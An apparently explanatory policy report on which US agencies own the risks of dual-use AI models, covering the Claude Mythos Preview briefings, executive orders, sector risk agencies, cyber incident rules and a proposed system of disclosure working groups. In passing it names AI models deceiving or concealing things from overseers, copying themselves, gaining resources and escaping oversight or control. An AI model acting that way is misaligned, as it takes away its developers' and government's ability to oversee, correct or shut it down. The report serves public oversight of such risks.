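# Which government agencies own the risks of dual-use AI: lead agencies, defender agencies and working groups

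## What it means for an agency to own an AI risk

Advanced AI models can help people make weapons or break into computer systems, and they may also act in ways that their developers did not intend and cannot easily stop. Governments already had agencies for weapons, disease and computer security before these models existed, so the natural approach is to assign each new risk to the agency whose work is most closely related. People in the field say that this agency "owns" the risk. Which agency owns which risk matters most in the United States, because most developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are there.

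In April 2026 one of those developers, Anthropic, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Instead, Anthropic gave it to a group of companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to help secure critical software against AI-driven attacks. Before anyone outside the company had access, Anthropic briefed senior US officials on what the model could do in attack and defence, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). The agencies briefed included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI models.

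Two weeks after the announcement, CISA still had no access to Mythos, although other agencies were already using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, was leading the administration's response, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). In June, an official told Defense One (2026) that Cairncross's office had yet to set clear parameters for how CISA should use the model. So CISA, the country's main civilian cyber defender, knew of the danger early and had a duty to defend against it, but for a while it could not examine the model.

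### Dual-use capabilities

Anthropic had found a dual-use capability, which is an ability of an AI model that can seriously threaten security or public safety and often also serves defence. The ability to find software flaws serves both attack and defence, because whoever finds a flaw can exploit it or patch it. Other dual-use capabilities are less useful for defence, or not useful for it at all.

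The term has no standard definition, and in export law "dual-use" means something different, namely goods with both commercial and military uses. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a proposal for getting early warnings to the right officials, borrowed their definition from President Joe Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023) in the Federal Register. Section 3(k) of the order describes a large model, trained on broad data and usable in many contexts, that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It lists three ways in which a model might pose such a risk:

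1. It makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, produce or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. It enables powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets.
3. It allows human control or oversight to fail, through deception or concealment.

The words "such as" introduce the list, so other dangers can also qualify. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards to keep users from the dangerous ability. This is sensible for planning, because users sometimes get round safeguards and a thief might copy the whole model.

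Unlike the weapons and cyberattacks on the list, loss of human control could happen without anyone wanting to do harm. The wording for this risk is rather narrow, because it mentions deception and concealment but not a model's capacity to plan over long periods or to copy itself. O'Brien and colleagues wanted future definitions to name those abilities, along with persuasion and manipulation. Many of the experts they interviewed complained that existing definitions were too vague. Under a vague definition, companies that fear liability may send an office too many trivial reports, and companies unsure of their legal protection may send none.

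President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025. The nearest official successor to its definition is the "covered frontier model" in *Executive Order 14409*, which Trump signed in June 2026. A model is covered if its cyber ability passes a classified threshold. The test does not cover the ability to help with biological weapons or a tendency to evade control, so the 2023 definition is still the better guide to the whole range of risks.

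### The departments involved

Besides handling energy policy, the Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have classified facilities and deep knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) contains the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the National Institutes of Health and an authority that supports the development of vaccines and other medical countermeasures. HHS would have to deal with a deliberate epidemic whether or not the attacker had used AI.

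The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Defense Department, which the current administration also calls the Department of War. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and has some of the government's best technical cybersecurity staff. Its director also commands the military's Cyber Command, so one person helps direct efforts both to break into foreign networks and to protect American ones.

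CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which also deals with terrorism and disasters. It defends civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure such as banks, hospitals and power plants. It had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director by June 2026, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices.

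At the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of sensitive technology, and CAISI tests AI models. CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The office was then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but this report calls it CAISI. It is a small office with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and in November 2026 it had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

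Treasury protects the financial system and had little to do with AI policy before Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced the model, and by June his department had a leading role in the government's plans.

### Five tasks

An agency can own an AI risk in at least five senses. It can test models, receive reports about them, prepare defences, respond to incidents, or regulate the developers. These tasks require different skills and legal powers, and an agency often has one task without the others.

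Testing means setting a model tasks to see what it can do. CAISI does this under voluntary agreements with developers, and it has a mandate to lead on abilities relevant to national security, including cyber and biology. It cannot punish anyone, because its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is not a regulator. O'Brien and colleagues counted that as an advantage, since companies may talk more openly to an office that can't punish them. But testers also need to recognize a dangerous answer, and for weapons some of that knowledge is classified. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models cross the cyber threshold, and NIST has only a consulting role. Horizon noted that OpenAI, among others, argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluation work.

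Reports of dual-use capabilities need a coordinator, an office that takes them in, sorts them and passes them to people who can act. The reports come from finders, meaning whoever first detects a capability, whether the developer, an outside evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher. Under Biden's order, developers had to report certain test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security, but *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) pointed out that the bureau had neither the task nor the resources to be the coordinator. The bureau shared little of what it received with the rest of the government. The 2026 arrangement is voluntary. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The White House finished the framework for this in August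 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't easily judge how reports travel.

Preparing defences is the work done after a warning and before any harm, such as patching software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and developing vaccines. A defender agency is a government body that can reduce the harm from a reported capability through this kind of work. Its ordinary powers matter more here than its knowledge of AI. For example, CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies even if it never tests a model. Companies can also be defenders. A developer can restrict access to its model, and a DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order.

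Treasury's new "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" has a defensive job, which is to organise the search for flaws in ordinary software and the distribution of patches, with help from AI companies and infrastructure operators. It does not coordinate capability reports, so a researcher who found that a model could help design a pathogen would have no reason to send the finding there.

Incident response starts once harm has begun or an attacker has got in. The FBI leads federal investigations of cyberattacks, and Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to hack. Kraprayoon and colleagues accepted the value of incident reports but wanted a system based on capabilities, because a warning before an attack can still prevent it. If a model itself were out of control, the first responder might be its developer rather than a government agency. O'Brien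 and colleagues thought the developer would probably be best placed to contain the model or shut it down.

Regulating means having the power to make a developer do something, or stop. Trump's order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that this leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part, or if 30 days is too short to find the danger. But the government has other powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, according to Horizon. The Bureau of Industry and Security supported that action, although the order had given the bureau no task. The office with the most power over a developer may therefore be one that takes no part in testing its models or preparing for an attack.

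### The defense gap

Because these tasks are spread across agencies, each risk needs a lead agency, the one body answerable for organising the government's work on it. Other agencies support the lead, which need not carry out every task itself. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggested the NNSA as lead for risks involving AI and nuclear weapons. The NNSA could lead while CAISI ran some of the tests and other agencies dealt with smuggling or export controls.

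In 2024 O'Brien and colleagues concluded that many AI risks had no clear lead agency. They reviewed the existing rules, interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, and described four gaps in the American system. Tests for dangerous capabilities were not robust enough. People who found such capabilities had reasons not to report them, such as fear of leaks or prosecution. No office had the mandate and resources to coordinate reports. The fourth, the "defense gap", was "a lack of clear ownership for specific risk areas", especially for risks unique to AI such as model autonomy and model deception. Model autonomy is a model's ability to pursue long tasks, gain resources or copy itself without human direction. Model deception is a model misleading its own developers or overseers, rather than a person using AI to fool the public.

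Biological and cyber risks are easier to assign because existing departments already have a duty to address them. Many agencies must defend against a threat whatever its source, so no new law is needed to make HHS responsible for a pathogen that an AI model helped design. HHS also has scientists who can judge how serious the design is. Much of the remedy is separate from the model, such as vaccines, DNA screening or, for CISA, software patches, so an agency can work on it while knowing fairly little about how the model functions. No existing department has a comparable starting point for autonomy and deception.

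A risk that is easier to assign may still have no settled owner. O'Brien and colleagues described a hypothetical case very like Mythos, in which a developer discovers before release that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. In their scenario, a coordinator alerts CISA, which checks the finding with its own testing capacity and alerts the White House. Several agencies then work with the developer to patch the flaws. In 2026 the developer did give early warning, but CISA could not use the model at first, and the June order divided the main tasks among Treasury, the NSA and CISA. Horizon remarked that few observers would have predicted Treasury's role even six months earlier, and it expected a comparable shock in biology to draw in a different set of agencies.

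In the cyber case, several agencies had the powers and the motive to step in. A residual risk, by contrast, falls in no agency's existing area, so no agency owns it by default, and autonomy is the clearest example. O'Brien and colleagues proposed that the coordinator handle such risks until a more suitable owner appeared. Executive Order 14409 sets up no such coordinator. Its threshold for covered frontier models measures only cyber ability, so a model that was unusually good at escaping oversight but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

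## How lead agencies already work for infrastructure and cyber incidents

The United States already has two systems for naming a lead agency when several departments have a stake in the same danger. One divides critical infrastructure into sectors and assigns each sector to a department. The other divides the work on each cyberattack by task. O'Brien and colleagues adapted the infrastructure system for the working groups they proposed in 2024.

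### Sixteen sectors and nine agencies

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would be debilitating for security, the economy or public health. Presidential directives sort these into 16 sectors. Each sector has a Sector Risk Management Agency (SRMA), the department or agency responsible for it, and some sectors have two. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives the current division:

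| Agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Homeland Security and the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
| Homeland Security and Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
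| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

Most sectors are matched with the obvious agency. Homeland Security has the most sectors, partly because its cyber agency, CISA, is responsible for partnerships with industry in all 16, delegates some to other departments and keeps the rest.

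AI is not its own critical infrastructure sector. Software developers come under the information technology sector, so a company like Anthropic presumably belongs there, with CISA as its sector risk management agency (SRMA). Homeland Security can recommend new sectors to the president. In 2021 it considered adding space and the bioeconomy but didn't formally recommend either.

Congress wrote the duties of an SRMA into law in January 2021. Under section 665d of title 6 of the U.S. Code, each one must:

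1. help owners and operators to find and reduce risks, and recommend security measures to them;
2. assess the sector's risks and rank them;
3. act as the sector's day-to-day contact in the federal government;
4. help information about threats to reach operators, CISA and other agencies;
5. support the response to incidents;
6. take part in emergency planning and exercises.

Nothing on this list lets an SRMA give orders to a company. Private companies own much of the infrastructure, and the agencies depend on their cooperation unless another law gives them the power to regulate. Even agencies with that power may not use it. The Transportation Security Administration, part of Homeland Security, was clearly responsible for pipelines and for years had the power to regulate their operators, but it preferred voluntary standards. It issued binding directives only after a ransomware attack on the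 Colonial Pipeline Company in 2021 disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week.

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), known as NSM-22, required more of SRMAs than the statute did. Each agency had to name an official, at assistant secretary level or above, who would be accountable for all of its sector work. Every two years it had to assess its sector's risks and write a plan to reduce them, with objective measures of success. It also had to develop minimum security requirements where the sector needed them. If the agency lacked the power to impose them, it had to draft a request to Congress for that power.

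Some risks cross sectors. A flaw in widely used software could affect banks and hospitals on the same day, and neither Treasury nor HHS would see the whole problem. Biden assigned such risks to CISA as "National Coordinator". The SRMAs were to send CISA data on their sectors, which it would combine. It would also look for dependencies between sectors and write a cross-sector assessment. A council of senior officials would settle disagreements between agencies by consensus, and those it couldn't settle would go to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.

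So infrastructure has a default owner of residual risk and a route for disputes, which is more than Executive Order 14409 provides for AI. But the arrangement covers only dangers to infrastructure. It would not cover a model that misled its developers until the deception threatened a power grid, a network or something else on the list.

Much of the daily contact between government and industry happens in councils. Each sector has had a government coordinating council, which the SRMA chairs and which includes state and local agencies. It has also had a self-organised sector coordinating council of companies and trade associations, which chose its own members. The two councils often met together. Companies are reluctant to describe their weaknesses in a meeting that competitors and journalists can attend, so in 2006 Homeland Security created a legal framework, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership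 Advisory Council, that exempted these meetings from the usual rules on openness.

The results were uneven. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2013 study in which fewer than half the sectors had strong groups of companies working on protection through the councils, and a 2023 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. SRMA officials told GAO that they had little or no money set aside for their sector duties, and that voluntary participation made it hard to know what was happening in their sectors. Only the Environmental Protection Agency had procedures for tracking whether its efforts worked. The U.S. Code requires GAO to report on the SRMAs' effectiveness every four years, so the next report is due by January 2027.

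### Changes since 2025

The Department of Homeland Security ended the 2006 framework on 13 March 2025. The sector councils could still meet, but they lost the guarantee of confidentiality. In the same decision, the department closed several of its advisory bodies, including its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board.

Five days later Trump signed Executive Order 14239, which called for states and local governments to take on more of the work and ordered a review of NSM-22. The national security adviser had until June 2025 to produce a new resilience strategy and until December to produce a national list of risks. In February 2026 the Congressional Research Service could find neither. Homeland Security told GAO that it had paused implementing NSM-22 during the review. The six duties in the statute still apply, because a president can't suspend an act of Congress by ordering a review.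 The pause affects what Biden added, such as the accountable official and the two-year plans.

The councils came back in the summer of 2026 as the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reported that meetings would again be exempt from the openness law. ANCHOR-CI now includes cross-sector, industry and regional councils as well as sector councils. HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure* reported that the framework runs for an initial two years and that the Secretary of Homeland Security can extend it.

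CISA has much more control than before, because it must approve each council's members and leaders. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official, wrote in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that this could make the system more consistent but could also take away the independence that helped council members speak candidly. Murray now runs a non-profit that coordinates across sectors, so she has an interest in how the councils develop. She also pointed out that cloud providers and data centre operators had never fit naturally into any of the 16 sectors, and that the new industry councils could give them a place. That would matter for AI, since frontier models run in those data centres.

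CISA took on this extra work while rebuilding after staffing cuts, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*. Its October 2026 strategic plan mentions AI only briefly, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*.

### Dividing a cyber incident by task

A serious cyberattack is a crime, leaves damage to repair and is often the work of a foreign government, so it doesn't fit neatly into one sector or department. The Obama administration addressed this in its *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), usually called PPD-41. The directive sets principles for every cyber incident and additional arrangements for "significant" ones, meaning those likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public health or similar interests.

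The directive names three kinds of work that should happen at the same time, each with a different lead. Threat response means pursuing the attacker, which includes collecting evidence, working out who is responsible and disrupting their operations. The Justice Department leads this through the FBI. Asset response means helping the victim and anyone else at risk, for example by closing vulnerabilities and warning other operators. The Department of Homeland Security leads this, now through CISA. Intelligence support means building a picture of the threat and finding the gaps in that picture, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads it.

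Suppose criminals lock the computers of a chain of hospitals. FBI agents gather evidence and try to identify the group. CISA helps the hospitals secure their systems and warns others that use the same software. Intelligence analysts look for links to a foreign state. HHS is involved because hospitals are its sector. It coordinates the government's assessment of how much patient care might suffer, but it doesn't take over the investigation or the repairs. The hospitals deal with their own patients, lawyers and reporters, since the government usually leaves those matters to a private victim.

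For a significant incident, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Committees of the National Security Council can order one, or any two of the agencies that regularly work on such incidents can request one. The agencies must form a group if the attack hits infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. Each agency keeps control of its own staff and powers, so the group can coordinate its members but can't command them. Because the work is divided by task, none of the three lead agencies is responsible for the incident as a whole.

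The directive also requires whichever agency first learns of an incident to tell the other relevant agencies quickly. A similar rule might have helped other agencies get the AI test results that the Bureau of Industry and Security largely kept to itself.

PPD-41 would fit some AI risks better than others. The White House defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that harms systems or is about to, and this may include a vulnerability that someone could exploit. The flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found could qualify. The model's ability to find more of them fits less well, because nothing has yet happened on a network, and an ability to help with biological weapons wouldn't fit at all. The directive's three tasks are easier to apply to AI than its definition. After a warning about a dangerous model, someone would still have to look for misuse, help the people at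 risk and find out whether foreign groups had the same ability.

### The first AI risk assessments

Biden's 2023 order gave the sector risk management agencies (SRMAs) 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors and told them to repeat the assessment every year. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the best evidence of how the sector system handles AI, because it checked all 17 of the first assessments. These came from nine agencies and covered each sector, with a separate assessment for elections, a subsector of government facilities. GAO took its six criteria from federal guidance on risk and asked experts inside and outside the office to validate them.

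| Criterion | Fully met | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Explained the method | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identified uses of AI in the sector | 17 | None |
| Identified potential risks | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluated the level of risk | 0 | All 17 fell short |
| Identified ways to reduce risk | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Matched those ways to particular risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

No assessment met all six. The agencies described the uses of AI well, and Homeland Security counted more than 150 beneficial uses across the assessments. Most also described threats, weaknesses and possible harm. But only one assessment gave how likely a threat was to materialise, and none had a measure that combined likelihood with the size of the harm. Without such a measure, an agency can't easily decide which risk to deal with first. GAO thought this helped to explain the last row of the table, because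 the agencies had listed remedies without knowing which risks most needed them.

The agencies had some good excuses, including a short ninety-day deadline and little data on how their sectors used AI or what had gone wrong. A precise probability for an AI-driven attack on a dam would have been mostly guesswork in January 2024. The agencies could still have produced a rough ranking, and might have done so if asked. But CISA did not ask for likelihood, a level of risk or a match between risks and remedies in the template it sent them, and most of the agencies followed that template.

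CISA issued a better template in August 2024, which asked for percentages or rankings and for remedies matched to uses of AI, but it still did not fully address likelihood. GAO recommended that Homeland Security fix this quickly and share the result with every SRMA. The department agreed and set a deadline of 31 March 2025. But Trump rescinded Biden's order days before the second round of assessments was due. In February 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open, and the department had moved its deadline to 31 March 2027, a delay it blamed on the pause in NSM-22.

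GAO withheld the departments' names for security reasons, so the audit doesn't show which did best. The exercise also didn't test whether departments could judge a frontier model. CISA's guidance covered attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or operation of AI that an operator has installed. Only the first of these overlaps much with dual-use capabilities. Even so, the test was fairly easy, since each agency assessed its own sector and had a form to fill in, yet the SRMAs mostly failed at the part that would have helped them set priorities.

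### Whether agencies should share a risk

In both systems, several agencies work on the same problem. Scholars of public administration have long disagreed about whether that is wasteful. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued that duplication can make government more reliable, just as spare parts can make a machine more reliable. If two agencies each miss a given danger one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only one time in a hundred.

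The AI risk assessments were not independent. Nine agencies worked separately, but most used the same template, so they tended to leave out the same things. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, called this kind of failure a common-mode error in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Two AI testing teams could make the same kind of error if both relied on the developer's own results.

Sagan also warned of shirking, in which guards at a nuclear site relax because they assume that other guards are watching. This can more than cancel the benefit of overlap. If two agencies count on each other and each misses the danger 40% of the time, both will miss it 16% of the time, which is worse than a single careful agency. Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) uses a formal model to examine when this is likely. Ting found that a second agency helps most when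 neither agency shares the aims of the official in charge. If one agency already shares those aims, adding a second may just give the first a reason to do less.

Congress keeps giving agencies overlapping powers. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi doubted that merging agencies was usually the answer. They preferred to keep the agencies' different kinds of expertise and manage the overlap through duties to consult, written agreements between agencies, joint rules and direction from the president. These tools take staff time and can slow decisions, but they are usually easier to get than a reorganisation by Congress.

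For AI, the case for overlap between agencies is strongest in testing, where the worst mistake is to miss a dangerous ability. A second team with its own methods is probably worth paying for, even if it mostly confirms what the first one found. The case is weaker for jobs like getting a patch to every hospital, where several agencies may know about the flaw and each may assume that another has alerted the hospitals. PPD-41 addresses this problem by making one agency the lead for helping victims, while leaving the others free to look for the attacker.

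## How the proposed defender working groups would operate

The systems for infrastructure and cyber incidents start from something under threat, such as a power grid, or from an attack that has already begun. Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, a 2024 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues, would start earlier, from what a model can do, so that agencies could prepare before anyone had misused it. It is named after a cybersecurity practice in which a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the vendor or a trusted go-between first, and goes public only once the vendor has had time to fix it.

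A dangerous capability may have no simple fix, so an early report mainly gives defenders time. They have that time only while hostile groups either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. A leak can reveal the capability, and theft, an open release or a rival developer's progress can give hostile groups access to such a model. If the model might escape control, the developer's security also has to be good enough to contain it.

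The 66 interviews shaped this design more than anything else. The researchers drafted a plan from existing documents and tried a workshop with seven people. They then switched to interviewing experts one at a time, revising the plan as criticism came in. By the end, the gaps they identified and the recommendations they made differed substantially from the ones they had started with. Interviews like these are a good way to find flaws in a plan, but they can't show how agencies would behave in an emergency. The researchers also didn't report how many experts supported each part of the plan.

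### From a finding to a response

The process begins with a finder, who may be a developer or an outside researcher. A developer would report to the coordinator, while an outside researcher would tell both the developer and the coordinator, making it harder for a company to hide a finding. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to require developers of the most advanced models to report, and to set a deadline. They didn't propose a specific deadline but pointed to the rules for cyber incidents, which give infrastructure operators 72 hours and federal agencies one hour.

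Finders would also need legal protection. In 2024 many employees and contractors of AI companies had signed non-disclosure agreements, and no whistleblower law covered them. Someone who got a model to infer nuclear secrets could in theory face prosecution for receiving them. The coordinator would have to resolve these legal problems early with Congress and other agencies.

A report would name the developer and the model, list all the tests for dual-use capabilities with their results, describe the safeguards, and state how much computing power the training used. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which are trade secrets that a thief could use to build a competing model.

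The coordinator's staff would then check that the report was in the right category, for example biology rather than cyber, and decide how urgent it was. They could judge urgency by adapting a system that Carnegie Mellon University developed and CISA uses for software vulnerabilities. It labels each vulnerability with the action the recipient should take, such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act", instead of giving it a severity score out of ten. Everyone would still have to agree on what the labels meant. O'Brien and colleagues noted that one person might call a capability "high" if it could cause ten deaths, and another only if it could cause a thousand.

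Next, the coordinator would send the report to a whole working group, by mailing list or something more secure. A working group is a standing group of agencies, often with companies and civil society, that handles one risk area under a lead agency. Its members would already know whom to work with. They would check whether the threat was real, write a response plan and divide up the work. Agencies might use the model to find and patch flaws, ask DNA suppliers to screen orders differently, impose export controls or warn allied governments. The developer could pause the release, and a cloud company could refuse to run the model.

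The most serious cases would go to the President and the National Security Council, but O'Brien and colleagues give slightly inconsistent rules for this. In their main text, the White House takes over coordination when a threat is pressing and could kill hundreds or thousands of people. In an appendix, they ask only that the President and the Council be told of a threat of hundreds of deaths. This difference could leave an agency unsure whether it was still in charge. Both rules also depend on a forecast, since a capability report arrives before anyone has died. The sector agencies had just shown in their AI risk assessments that they struggled to estimate likelihood.

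This design centralises reporting because someone who finds a risk may not know whom to tell. A single office would also give companies one set of forms and rules instead of a different set at each agency. The government already has clearinghouses of this kind, such as the National Counterterrorism Center and the Treasury office that collects reports of suspicious payments. Companies could still go directly to an agency they knew. O'Brien and colleagues spread the work of defence among agencies, as the sector system does, because it needs specialists, and an office that is good at sorting reports will not be good at both vaccines and power grids.

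### Six groups and their leads

The proposed leads were tentative, and the President or Congress would make the final choice.

| Risk area | Proposed lead | Other proposed members include |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Homeland Security | Its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office; Energy; State; Commerce; the Defense Threat Reduction Agency |
| Biological weapons | HHS | The same Homeland Security office; State; Commerce; the Defense Threat Reduction Agency; several parts of HHS |
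| Cyberattacks | CISA | Cybersecurity offices at Energy and Treasury |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | NNSA | The same Homeland Security office; State; Commerce |
| Deception, persuasion, manipulation and political strategy | CISA | The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force; State's Global Engagement Center; the Federal Election Commission; the Federal Trade Commission |
| Model autonomy | A team inside the coordinator | Treasury's cybersecurity and financial intelligence offices |

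Every group would also include CAISI, for its knowledge of AI, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, for oversight. National Science Foundation staff who help run a national pool of AI research resources would join too. CISA's infrastructure division would take part when critical infrastructure was at risk, and the Justice Department when a case might lead to prosecution.

None of the proposed groups includes the NSA. Two years after the proposal, Trump's order gave the NSA's director the job of deciding which models cross the cyber threshold, so the cyber group as proposed would now lack the agency that makes the main decision.

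### Two scenarios

O'Brien and colleagues illustrated the process with two invented cases. In the cyber case, which resembles that of Claude Mythos Preview, the early warning lets agencies patch flaws across several infrastructure sectors. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect. This outcome depends on the year's head start and on operators installing the patches.

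In the biological case, a company develops a tool that designs viruses, and each version produces more workable designs than the last. Academic researchers test the newest version before release and find that it could help someone make a pathogen that spreads more easily. DNA suppliers mostly screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences, so they may miss the tool's designs, which can have different sequences but the same function. The coordinator sends the researchers' report to the biological group, and a Defense Department laboratory tests the finding. In the longer term, the developer limits access to vetted users, DNA suppliers work on screening by function, and HHS explores using the tool to design vaccines.

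The biological case is harder. In the scenario, other developers are forecast to need only 6 to 12 months to build something similar, and new screening methods and vaccines could easily take longer. O'Brien and colleagues name the lead here as "DoD/HHS", but in their appendix they give the job to HHS alone. Even in a made-up example, sticking to one lead was difficult when one department had the mandate and another had the laboratory. If the tool is open-source, as they describe it in their summary, limits on access would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

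Both cases involve American companies, because the proposal covers only US companies, law and government. A finding about a model from China or Britain would have to be handled some other way.

### What $8 million would buy

O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the coordinator would need about $8 million a year at first. Of this, $6 million would pay for 15 staff at $400,000 each, $1.5 million for technology, $300,000 for outreach and $200,000 for training. They adapted the figures from CISA's budget for managing software vulnerabilities and assumed 100 to 1,000 reports a year.

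At 100 reports, each would cost $80,000 and each staff member would handle about 7. At 1,000 reports, each would cost $8,000 and each staff member would handle about 67, or one every three or four working days.

The low end looks more realistic for the developers' own reports. O'Brien and colleagues expected most reports to come from 5 to 10 companies that ran tests about four times a year. If each round produced one report for each of the six risk areas, the total would be 120 to 240 a year. Independent researchers and the public might send many more, and those would take longer to check because the staff wouldn't know the senders. Trusted senders could sign their reports electronically to move them to the front of the queue.

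The money would pay for sorting reports but generally not for verifying them. In three or four days, a specialist could read the test results, call the developer and pick the right working group. Repeating a serious set of tests would take longer, and finding out in a secure laboratory whether a virus design works would take much longer. With $80,000 a report, the office could perhaps repeat some of the software tests if the developer gave it access.

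O'Brien and colleagues left verification to the working groups and asked Congress to fund CAISI to help other agencies test models, but they didn't estimate the cost of either. They also wanted a way to check that companies' reports were complete and accurate, but didn't budget for it. The $8 million therefore covers only the central office. The whole system would cost more, probably a lot more for biology.

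### Which of the named offices survive

The list of members dates from June 2024, and several of the offices listed have since closed or shrunk. The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office was supposed to be in three of the groups. Congress broke it up in the 2026 spending act for Homeland Security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*. Its work on risk and its biosurveillance centre went to the Secretary's office, and its training and its support for local responders went to FEMA. The department's research arm and the border agency took most of the rest.

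The functions therefore still exist, but they are scattered, and a civil service coordinator oversees them instead of the assistant secretary who used to run the office. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, expected this to significantly reduce the work's influence within the department. The chemical group would probably suffer most, because Homeland Security was going to lead it and no longer has a specialist office to put in charge. The administration had wanted to move most of the office into CISA, which would at least have kept much of it together.

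The proposed nuclear group included one entry that was out of date from the start, the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, which had already become part of the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office by 2019.

CISA, the proposed lead for two groups, had 3,395 staff in September 2024 and 2,285 in March 2026, the Congressional Research Service found. The head of its infrastructure security work, which was to support all six groups, left for the White House cyber office in June 2026. CISA was then preparing to hire hundreds of people, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD*. In November it still had an acting director. Trump had nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, who was due before a Senate committee on 19 November, according to McKay (2026) in *Who’s Going to Protect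 America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*

The deception group has lost the most. Michigan Public (2025) reported that CISA put its staff working on foreign disinformation on leave. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's task force on 5 February 2025, her first day in office, according to CBS News. Congress had already let funding for the State Department's Global Engagement Center lapse in December 2024, Lawfare reported, and the department closed the centre's successor the following April. CISA can still lead the group, but without many of its specialists, and two of the four bodies from outside CISA no longer exist.

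These closures were deliberate. According to ASIS International, critics of the Global Engagement Center accused it of censoring American conservatives. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended closing its successor as a return to free speech. A president who agreed with those critics would be unlikely to rebuild the group in its original form.

The nuclear group's lead has fared much better. The Energy Department's November 2025 reorganisation did not cut any NNSA office, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE reorganization’s impact on nuclear*. It also kept Energy's cybersecurity office, a member of the cyber group. The autonomy group has no lead, because its lead was to be part of a coordinator that neither Congress nor the President has created.

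### Where to put the coordinator

O'Brien and colleagues saw no obvious choice of office to host the coordinator. They wanted one with technical expertise, good relations with companies and agencies, independence and very tight security, and they named four candidates. Kraprayoon and colleagues had all worked on that proposal, and in a shorter memo the same month they chose the Bureau of Industry and Security.

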